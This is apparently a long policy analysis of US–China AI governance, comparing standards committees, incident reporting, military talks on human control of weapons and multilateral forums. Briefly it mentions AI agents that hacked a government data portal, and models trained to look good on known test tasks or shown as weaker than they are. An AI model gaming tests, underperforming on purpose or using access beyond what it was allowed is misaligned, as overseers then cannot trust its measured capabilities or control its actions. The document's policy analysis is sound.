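In China, the expertise appears to be spread over several organisations. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is listed first among the drafters of the Chinese version of ISO/IEC 42001. The list also includes a testing institute in Guangzhou and a certification company in Beijing, both with CESI in their names. The writing team for Hu and Yang's report came mostly from another institution, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. An American official who wants to compare test methods may first have to find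 out which of these organisations tests frontier models and which one the Chinese government listens to.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that each side would probably need technical staff for the incident channel, and that they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Staff at an existing institution would have the advantage of seeing ordinary test results all year, so they would have some idea of what counts as unusual when an alert arrived.

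Several governments have also linked their AI safety institutes in an international network, where testers can compare methods without waiting for a summit. The network helps with the US–China problem only to the extent that Chinese testers take part. Chinese laboratories may have no reason to accept results from a method that the American office refined with its allies, even if the method is excellent.

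### Where the two national approaches overlap

VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* compares the AI policies both governments announced in October 2026. The Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that call for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Days earlier, Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to assess risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do.

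| | China's October guidelines | The US task force |
|---|---|---|
| Work on incidents | Warning and emergency-response systems | Expected review of how companies report breaches, cyberattacks and other incidents |
| Usual method of control | Central oversight of companies, applications and content | Voluntary commitments and agencies' existing powers |
| Next step | Agencies write the detailed standards and enforcement rules | Recommendations, due around the start of February 2027 |
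| Main aim beside safety | Wider use of AI in industry and technological self-reliance | Keeping the American lead |

Incident reporting is the clearest shared interest. Both governments want to learn sooner when an AI system has done something dangerous, and neither has finished designing its reporting system. Now is a good time for specialists to compare forms and definitions, because reporting rules are harder to change once companies have built their procedures around them.

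But neither initiative yet sets a test that a frontier model has to pass, and "safety" means different things in the two countries. Chinese regulators use it to cover politically sensitive content as well as cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. If a Chinese agency reported that a model had passed its safety assessment, an American reader would need to know how much of the assessment dealt with cyberattacks and how much with political content. Testers from the two countries could quickly clear this up by exchanging lists of what their assessments cover.

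The management standard also contains a small overlap. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to NIST's AI risk management framework for an account of who does what during an AI system's life. The Chinese version changes very little, so it presumably keeps the reference. If so, a Chinese national standard refers its readers to an American government document, and nobody seems to have objected.

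### What scientists' dialogues add

Meetings between private experts can cover subjects that neither government is ready to discuss. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries to agree on joint statements. Policy institutes hold more practical events. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes one at the Brookings Institution in Washington, where experts discussed workable ways to run the official talks.

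A joint statement by scientists shows that people in both countries who understand the technology can agree, which matters when politicians assume that they cannot. The statement's effect on governments is harder to establish. If an official text later resembles the scientists' wording, officials may have taken it from them, or both may have drawn on the same public debate. To tell the difference, an outsider would need drafts or an account from someone who was present. The commentary in 玉渊谭天 drew on Track 2 participants, but their influence can be traced only as far as that published article.

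At Versailles, SC 42 thanked several working-group leaders, including Ning Sun, a Chinese expert. China nominated Wanzhong Ma to edit a proposed standard on describing machine-learning models. Both names also appear, surname first, among the main drafters of China's version of ISO/IEC 42001, issued the month after the Versailles meeting. They are almost certainly the same people. Experts who negotiate in the international committee thus also write the national text, and anyone can trace the wording from one document to the other.

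### The best argument for the technical route

Shared methods would make government talks more informative. If both countries used the same reporting form, a Chinese claim that a new model had passed its tests would include the details a specialist needs to judge it, such as how many attempts the testers made and which tools the model had. Without the form, American officials have to take the claim on trust or ignore it.

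Technical bodies have also avoided the governments' dispute over the term "super intelligence". The American and Chinese versions of ISO/IEC 42001 both take their terms from ISO/IEC 22989, which the committee published in 2022. That vocabulary is unlikely to settle what counts as a serious loss of control over an AI agent, because few such agents existed when the experts wrote it. But the committee had appointed an editor for an amendment by late 2024, and it plans to review the whole document before a regular ISO review in 2027. It could add a definition to the document without either president's approval.

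Meetings on subjects such as the taxonomy of AI methods get little press coverage, so experts can compromise on a definition without having to defend it publicly. The drawback is that senior officials may overlook the work too. A good test method can go unused for years if no minister tells laboratories to adopt it.

The same people also stay involved for years. Diab has chaired SC 42 since it was founded, and its first committee manager, Heather Benko of ANSI, was still in the post in 2024. By the end of his present term, Diab will have served under two presidents and three administrations. Some of the Chinese experts work on several projects. Jiang Yan and Mei Jingqing of the chip company Enflame helped draft the Chinese management standard and also worked on the World Internet Conference report, as did Chris Brown of the British Standards Institution. People who have argued over drafts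 for years know which of their counterparts' objections are serious. The economic channel, by contrast, relies heavily on Bessent and He.

Beijing reportedly prefers technical talks, so a working group of testers under the AI dialogue would be a natural way to use this experience. The ministers would give the group a mandate and a deadline, which SC 42 cannot do, and the testers could start from the committee's work on vocabulary and testing. Agreement among testers on a common reporting form would not necessarily lead either government to make political commitments.

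### Rivalry over standards

Critics of this route point out that countries compete over standards. The United States and China both want to lead, and both claim to. ANSI's *Using AI Responsibly* (2023), which announced the management standard that December, credited the United States in its headline with leading the work. China's market regulator says that China has led 78 international AI standards, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. Of these, 29 deal with general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 with particular industries. The regulator does not explain what "led" means, so the number is a poor measure of influence, though it is good evidence that Beijing tracks how many standards it leads.

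The Chinese effort is also a matter of state policy. The government set a target of creating more than 50 new national and industrial AI standards by 2026 and taking part in more than 20 international ones, according to Science and Technology Daily's *National Industrial Standards for AI* (2025). CSET's translation of the plan behind the target, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, opens with a statement that the plan carries out directives of the Party's central leadership. An American delegate may reasonably wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a professional opinion or following an instruction, and a Chinese delegate could wonder the same about a group whose participants include the National Security Agency.

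The votes at Versailles roughly show how much this rivalry affects the committee. Members considered six requests to open a ballot on a new project, and the resolutions list the proposed editor and the countries that objected.

| Subject of the proposed project | Proposed editor from | Countries that objected |
|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States |
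| Removing personal identities from training data | India | United States |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Documenting the ethical implications of an application | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom |
| Teams of humans and machines | Japan | None |
| Quality of data produced by generative AI | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |

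The United States opposed the Chinese-led proposal, but it also opposed all three Indian-led ones, and Britain objected more often than the United States across the meeting. China did not object to or abstain on any resolution. The resolutions don't include reasons, so the United States may have opposed the Chinese project because it was Chinese. The pattern looks more like an ordinary disagreement about which projects deserve the committee's time. All six requests went forward despite the objections.

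One meeting two years ago is weak evidence, and none of the six subjects was as sensitive as a test for cyberattack skills. Rivalry could well intensify as the committee's work moves closer to frontier models. China says it has worked with several countries on an international proposal for managing the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and attempts to corrupt a model through its training data. The American delegates' response to that proposal will be better evidence than the votes at Versailles.

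Competition for influence does not by itself make a standard worse. A country that wants its text to succeed needs the support of three-quarters of the voters, which it usually wins by accepting their amendments. The greater danger is that both sides settle for wording too general for anyone to object to. ISO/IEC 42001 comes close to this, and both countries easily adopted it for national use.

### What a shared test can give away

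The second objection, that sharing tests gives away sensitive information, is harder to answer. To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, experts write a set of tasks, find the best way to get the model to attempt them, and score the results. If American testers share the tasks, Chinese readers learn which attacks the Americans fear. Sharing the methods could help others get better performance from their own models, and sharing the scores reveals how capable the American model is. A developer who has seen the tasks can also train a model to behave well on them, after which the test measures very little.

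Both governments therefore have good reasons to keep part of their testing secret. Triolo similarly thought the durability of the incident channel would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

US and Chinese testers can share much about their methods without revealing their test tasks or scores. They can agree on how many attempts make a fair trial, when to switch off safeguards, how to report uncertainty and what qualifications an outside examiner should have. Sharing this would not help a rival attack a power station, for example. The two sides could also write a few harmless practice tasks together and run them on older models that anyone can download, to check whether their laboratories get the same results by the same method. If the results differed, the testers would learn something about their methods without putting any secrets at risk.

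A laboratory could still fill in the agreed form honestly after using easy tasks, and only someone who inspected the tasks would know. Each government could have its own cleared experts inspect the tasks used in its own country and vouch for their difficulty. The other side would then be relying on a government's word again, though on a narrower and more precise statement than before. That may be enough for accidents and criminal misuse, where both countries want to find the danger, but probably not for military systems, where the tester has a motive to make the model look weaker than it is.

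## The case for talks between defence establishments

American and Chinese officers already meet several times a year, and they work for the institutions whose AI errors could kill the most people. They discuss how to communicate in a crisis, how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, and what each side dislikes about the other's conduct. The public summaries of their meetings between December 2025 and November 2026 do not mention AI. These summaries are short, so the officers may have discussed it anyway. The two countries' presidents reached the two known understandings on military AI, in November 2024 and November 2026.

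### What the military meetings handle

| Venue | Subject | Recent meetings | AI in the public summaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | How the two sides would reach each other in a crisis | 2–3 November 2026, Washington | No |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Safety of ships and aircraft that meet | 28–29 May 2026, Hawaii; 18–20 November 2026, Shanghai | No |
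| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | General defence policy and complaints | 15–16 December 2025, Washington | No |
| Contacts between theatre commanders | Direct acquaintance between officers whose forces meet | Late summer 2026, Victoria, Canada | No |
| Planned memorandum on crisis communication | Contact before and during a crisis | Still under negotiation in November 2026 | No text yet |

The maritime meetings stem from an agreement the two defence ministers signed in January 1998, which UDN describes as the first confidence-building mechanism between the two militaries. Senior officers meet annually, and a working group handles the details. Much of the discussion concerns the Rules of Behavior, which the two countries agreed in 2014. Under these rules, crews should avoid, for example, aiming guns or fire-control radar at the other side's ships.

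US Indo-Pacific Command, which commands American forces in the region, described the Shanghai sessions as "discussions between operators", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), so some participants know what happens on a ship's bridge or in a cockpit. UDN reported that the American side included officers from the Pacific Fleet, the air force and the coast guard, and that China did not publish a list of its participants. China's defence ministry called the talks candid and practical, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

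The Defense Policy Coordination Talks are broader and more political. In the 19th round, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon's senior official for China policy, met Major General Ye Jiang of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Smith supported more communication between the two militaries to calm crises, and restated that the United States would defend its interests in the region, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). The previous round, in Beijing in September 2024, covered Russia's defence industry, the South China Sea, Taiwan and North Korea, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Delegation Concludes Military Talks With China*. Either side could easily raise AI at these talks, but the participants mostly state positions, so a detailed rule would have to come from one of the working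 groups.

Contact between commanders resumed in 2026 after a two-year gap. General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command covers the Taiwan Strait and the East China Sea, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, at a conference of defence chiefs in Canada. The Korea Times dates the meeting to September, while other reports date it to August. Describing the trip on 4 September, a Chinese spokesperson mentioned a speech on regional peace and meetings with several delegations (Global Times, 2026). If a software failure sent a drone across a line near Taiwan, Yang and Paparo would be among the first to have to interpret the incident.

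Paparo and US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth may also visit China. Paparo's would be the first visit by a head of Indo-Pacific Command since 2015, UDN noted. China's defence ministry did not confirm the visit when reporters asked in November.

### How old the crisis working group is

Press reports disagree about whether the Washington meeting of 2–3 November was the crisis working group's first. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* called it the first. So did Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*, which added that the group arose from the September understanding between Trump and Xi. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reported that China's defence ministry called it the fourth.

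The official record supports the Chinese ministry. A Pentagon press release, which Defense-Aerospace (2020) reprinted, announced that the first Crisis Communications Working Group had met by video on 28 and 29 October 2020. The group's name is now one word longer, but the group covers the same subject, and the Chinese delegates in both years included officials from the military's office for international cooperation. The press reports probably garbled a true statement, which UA.News also printed, that the November meeting was the first since China announced on 26 September that the two sides would speed up work on a memorandum.

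The group's results look more modest given how long it has existed. In 2020 the delegates agreed that it was important to establish ways of communicating quickly in a crisis. In November 2026 they agreed that it was important to develop practical ways of communicating to reduce risk. They were still working on the same task, although the two governments had set up or restored some contacts in the meantime and Beijing had suspended several of them in 2022.

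The memorandum is supposed to complete that task. So far, most public statements about it have come from the Chinese government, and American statements after the September summit did not mention it, Diário de Notícias reported. In November the two militaries were still trying to finish the text, and disagreement among officials in Washington was slowing progress, according to The Korea Times. The Pentagon said only that participants in the November meeting had discussed additional channels and that talks would continue in the coming months.

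Elbridge Colby, whose Pentagon policy office leads the American side, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China. That sounds favourable to a memorandum, though he did not promise one. If the two sides finish it, they could easily include AI by listing the malfunction of an automated system among the events that call for immediate contact. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

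### Lima, November 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It also said that both leaders wanted to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government echoed the White House in its own written summary of the meeting.

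China had never made this statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step. The two countries had held formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but Asia Financial reported a general belief that they had not covered nuclear decisions.

The leaders did not define "human control" or say where a decision begins. If an AI system reads satellite data and reports incoming missiles, a president might have only a few minutes to respond and order a launch. A human would have made the decision, as the Lima understanding requires, but solely on the basis of a machine's report. The United States had already tried to address this problem in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and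 executing" the president's decision. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself. Extending it to the information given to the president would bring in early-warning systems, which both countries guard very closely.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is still Bessent's CNBC interview of 20 November. The Czech news site Volný pointed out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that Bessent gave no details, so the presidents may have agreed on rules or merely found that they shared an opinion.

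Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview. He first said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this would cover a warship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would still allow the gun. Later he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times. This is narrower still, because it would allow a general to approve a campaign on the first day and let software choose the targets for weeks.

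Nobody has publicly defined "major", "involved" or "autonomous". Volný asked whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, eight days after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

China has not confirmed the military part of the agreement. According to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*, China's account of the meeting describes Trump welcoming cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" but does not mention weapons. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that the White House did not answer The Epoch Times' request for comment on the agreement. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", a phrase open to many readings.

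The understanding appears in no published joint text. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia did release a four-point declaration in Shenzhen that day, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. It affirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Full text* (2026). All three governments published nearly identical versions, as Ozimek (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*.

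The declaration does not mention AI. Russia's participation may explain why it leaves out an understanding between Washington and Beijing. The absence of the Lima sentence on human control is harder to explain, because that sentence would have fitted into the point about nuclear war. The planned dialogue on nuclear risks could still take it up.

There is still good reason to think Xi agreed to something like what Bessent described. In March 2026 China's defence ministry said that humans must lead in military uses of AI, according to etnet's *【大國博弈】劍指美國AI軍事化，中國國防部：反對利用AI損害他國主權和領土安全*. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said all the weapon systems involved must stay under human control, according to MGR Online's *จีนเตือนสหรัฐฯ อย่าให้ AI ตัดสิน "เป็นตาย" ในสมรภูมิ หวั่นซ้ำรอยหนังไซไฟชื่อดัง* (2026). Xi could therefore accept Bessent's sentence without changing Chinese policy. This makes Bessent's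 account more believable, but it also makes the agreement less valuable, because a government that promises only what is already its policy is unlikely to change what its forces do.

Jiang was criticising the United States at the time, and he warned of a future like the one in the film *The Terminator*. The Pentagon had reportedly pressed technology companies to let it use AI without restrictions, and American forces had used AI tools heavily in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Beijing therefore has a propaganda interest as well as a safety interest in the principle of human control, and American officers are likely to notice the propaganda interest first.

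### What each country has signed elsewhere

Both countries also attend international meetings on military AI. The best known are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The texts in the table are not legally binding.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, REAIM summit in The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
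| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | 2023 | Led the effort | Did not join |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
| Blueprint for action, REAIM summit in Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Declaration, REAIM summit in A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Until 2024 the United States usually supported these texts, while China usually did not. By the summit in A Coruña, Spain, the Trump administration was also withholding support.

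The Seoul text called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but accepted a similar sentence from Biden in Lima two months later. Beijing may have objected to other parts of the long Seoul document, or may have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States. Either way, its refusal to sign in a large forum did not mean that it rejected the principle. This is encouraging for the defence channel because it suggests that two-way talks can sometimes secure agreement when a multilateral summit cannot.

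The Political Declaration is the most practical of these texts for military officers. It recommends that armed forces have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, test systems for the conditions in which they will operate, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. China is unlikely to join a declaration that Washington drafted, but the two militaries could discuss the same practices one at a time without mentioning their source.

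The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which both countries have joined. Its members work by consensus, so either country can block a text. In 2019 they accepted guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. The United States and China thus endorsed human responsibility in principle seven years before Shenzhen, but they have not agreed on what it requires.

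China has said at the Geneva talks that an autonomous weapon is unacceptable if it combines certain features, including operating without human intervention at any stage and being impossible to stop once started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside this definition. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders and lawyers to decide what is appropriate. Each country could truthfully say that it keeps humans involved while building weapons that the other considers dangerously independent. Bessent's wording leaves the same room for disagreement, and only people who know how the weapons work can bring the two countries' interpretations closer together.

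At the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, in September 2026, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, urged countries to hold security dialogues on AI and share their experience of its risks, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*. The Pentagon sent Cynthia Carras, its principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, who also represented the United States at the crisis working group in Washington seven weeks later. Neither side reported discussing Dong's appeal there.

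### Why the armed forces should be in the talks

The danger grows as both militaries try to act faster, because each side's gain in speed leaves the other less time to check whether a warning is real. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does. Frudd reported that Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

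Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. An officer might formally approve every strike and still have no time to question any of them. Trade negotiators can agree that this would be bad, and engineers can measure how often a system makes mistakes, but the armed forces have to decide how long an officer gets to check a recommendation, what information appears on the screen and who can reject it.

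To turn the Shenzhen understanding into a rule, the two sides would have to agree on which actions count as major and what a human must do before one begins. Each military would then have to write this into its orders, change its equipment where necessary and train its officers. It would also need to record who approved what, or it could not investigate a failure. Bessent could perhaps negotiate the initial agreement, but he has no way to carry out the rest.

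Presidents and legislators can also order these changes, so supporters overstate their case if they say that only the armed forces can make them. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military as it adopts AI, but Congress has not passed either. Officers would still have to work out what such an order means for a submarine or an air-defence battery. If they have no part in the talks, the two governments may agree to wording that one military interprets strictly and the other loosely.

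The maritime rules are a good model because neither navy has to explain how it plans to fight, and crews can see whether the other side obeys them. The two militaries could extend these rules to uncrewed ships and aircraft by agreeing how such craft identify themselves, how far away they stay and how the other side can reach the people controlling them. If a Chinese drone boat came too close to an American destroyer and nobody answered on the agreed frequency, the destroyer's crew would have evidence of a breach. This would be a modest but real commitment on military AI, and the two sides could review it at their annual maritime meeting.

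Liao also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, worsen or prolong a war. This weakens the claim that military AI deserves priority, because the most frightening cases remain partly guesswork. The crisis working group could usefully discuss an invented incident, such as a patrol drone that misidentifies a fishing boat and fires. Each delegate could explain whom they would call, what they would want to hear and how long they could wait. An hour of this might teach them more about the planned memorandum than another discussion of why communication matters.

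### The problem of secrecy

The main objection is that neither military will tell the other how it really uses AI. This is largely true, and for good reasons. A navy that knows how an enemy's targeting software recognises ships can disguise its own ships. A commander who knows the other side must wait for human approval knows how long he has to strike first. Each side may also want to exaggerate its restraint in peacetime and its speed in a crisis.

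Armed forces have made useful arrangements without revealing military secrets. According to The Watch, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They did not have to share their war plans to do it. Rules for uncrewed ships would reveal little, because each side can already watch the other's ships. If the two sides promised to call when an automated system malfunctioned, a call would reveal the malfunction, but the other side may have noticed it anyway. The Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, and the Chinese military could publish something similar without describing any particular weapon.

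The Lima understanding on nuclear decisions can also be worth something even though nobody can verify compliance. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up his own control over whether his country survived, so Trump and Xi both have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves, whatever the other does. Secrecy is a bigger problem for early warning, because both militaries want the fastest possible alerts and neither will explain how it produces them.

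The incentives are worse for conventional weapons. A ship that waits for a human to approve each shot may be sunk by one that does not. Both militaries will therefore be tempted to reduce human approval to a formality, and outsiders could not easily tell, because the log entry can be the same whether an officer studied a target for ten minutes or approved two hundred in an hour. The broad promise that Bessent described has this problem, so defence talks would do better to start with nuclear decisions and encounters at sea, where the two sides either want the same thing or can see what the other is doing.

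## The case for the United Nations and other multilateral forums

The case for the United Nations starts with the countries that talks between the United States and China leave out, including those that will use American and Chinese AI models without building their own. China often makes this case, while the United States says it does not want global rules at all. Yet both governments attend many of the same forums and have endorsed several of the same texts.

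### Beijing's reasons

On the Monday after the Washington summit of September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and said in the same answer that the UN should have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing does not present the two routes as alternatives. In July, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, had described the UN as the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

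One argument for multilateral forums is legitimacy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern a technology that affects everyone, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN also argued in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that the countries most exposed to AI's effects have had the least say in the rules. The Australian government, whose data portal OpenAI's agents hacked, has no seat in the US–China dialogue.

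Beijing also has an interest in giving other countries a voice. Jia said digital sovereignty means countries can choose AI products without being forced to take sides. Some would choose Chinese products, while Washington is trying to spread American ones. This helps explain why China promotes the principle so actively, though it does not make the principle wrong.

UN texts outlast the people who negotiate them, which supporters of the UN could cite as an advantage over the AI dialogue, since that depends heavily on Trump and Xi. The policies behind the texts are much less durable. The United States led a UN resolution on trustworthy AI in 2024, under President Biden, and although the resolution still stands, Trump opposes global regulation.

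### What Washington objects to

Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen about that opposition, and his officials had already acted on it. Before G20 technology ministers met in September, a White House official said Washington would press them not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

However, the administration is willing to sign texts with large groups of countries. In June it held a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement there favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Washington objects to shared rules and to institutions that might enforce them, so it might still accept a forum that only compares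 evidence or agrees on vocabulary.

### What the forums have produced

| Forum | Main product | Does it bind governments? | Does it address frontier-model risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Two resolutions on AI, 2024 | No | Not specifically |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session, July 2026 | No | Only within a broad theme of safe AI |
| UN scientific panel | Preliminary report, 2026 | No | Yes, but without recommendations |
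| AI summits | Declarations, from Bletchley Park (2023) to India (2026) | No | Bletchley did; India's has general language on security |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement, July 2026 | Probably its members, on running the organisation | Not in its published aims |
| G20 | Carolina Principles, September 2026 | No | No |
| APEC | Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | No | No, though it lists malicious use of AI as a risk |

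#### The General Assembly and the Geneva dialogue

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations. In 2024 it adopted two on AI, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. China led the second, in July, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each government let the other's resolution pass, which was easier because neither resolution imposed specific obligations.

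The Assembly later created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. Jia spoke for China on narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. The United States took part at working level, and Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. The published summaries of the two speeches do not mention the dangers of frontier models.

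The preparations for Geneva suggest that many other governments have different priorities too. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the UN will produce rules on frontier models. The states with the votes mostly want better access to the technology, and a text that satisfied them could contain little about testing it.

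The dialogue also has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although more than 500 of the submissions included a request for the process to continue.

#### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the dialogue, comes closer to the subject of the US–China talks. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for a three-year term. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

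In its preliminary report, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also said that governments need scientific evidence before they act but may get it too late. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That is sensible for a panel that has to serve both Washington and Beijing, but someone else must then turn the findings into rules.

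One of the panel's findings supports two-way talks between the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues report the panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A rule that both countries kept would therefore cover about 90% of that computing power. The other 191 UN members would add legitimacy to such a rule and could report incidents on their own territory, but they could not make up for the absence of either country.

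### From Bletchley Park to India

The best precedent for a large forum on frontier models is the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The United States, China, India and other countries signed a declaration there, agreeing to work together to manage the risks of these models, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). The declaration created no duties that an outsider could check, but by signing it the United States and China both endorsed the idea that the most capable models pose a distinct problem, almost three years before Bessent and He discussed the subject in New York.

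Later summits moved away from it. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the main declaration, which promoted open, inclusive and sustainable AI, according to *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025). At the AI Impact Summit in India a year later, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration that covered skills, energy use, science and economic growth. On security, they recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. They also proposed the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary and non-binding collection of shared tools and benchmarks.

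The summits gained supporters as their subject widened. Widening it may have been reasonable for the hosts, since a summit about frontier models offers little to countries that don't have any. For US–China cooperation on safety, though, the short 2023 declaration was more useful than the longer ones that followed.

### China's new organisation

China is also setting up its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories want to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

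WAICO fits poorly with Beijing's view that the UN should be the main channel. Its founders promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. But the organisation is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) noted, citing Caixin. Xi presented it as a response to the Global South (the world's poorer and developing countries) and promised them 5,000 training places. He also called for keeping AI under human control and objected to stretching the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

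Experts at a closed Brookings Institution discussion a week after the signing described WAICO as mainly an exercise in appearances, with no clear commitments, no Western members and few African ones. The last criticism is too harsh. Ten of the founders are African and 12 are Asian, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). The complaint about commitments is harder to answer, because the published aims include no test, reporting duty or limit for developers of frontier models.

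Several participants also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. The camps do overlap, since Kazakhstan has joined both. But WAICO cannot bring Washington and Beijing together unless the United States joins, and nothing in American policy suggests that it will.

### What China accepted at the G20

The G20 is a better test of what the two governments can sign together, because both are members. Technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026 and adopted the American-drafted *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that all the members endorsed them, including China and Russia. The principles are non-binding and go to the leaders in Miami in December for formal adoption.

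The ministers agreed to apply existing rules to new technologies and to write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot handle. They also agreed to consider what is lost by delaying a useful product. Eastland reported that the document included an instruction to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published principles contain no such sentence. Either Washington gave up that demand or the ministers considered the preference for existing rules close enough.

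China had reason to agree. The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", and Beijing defends sovereignty at least as firmly as Washington does. Each government wants to write its own AI rules without interference, so both can easily sign a text that lets them do so. The text does not settle what they owe each other.

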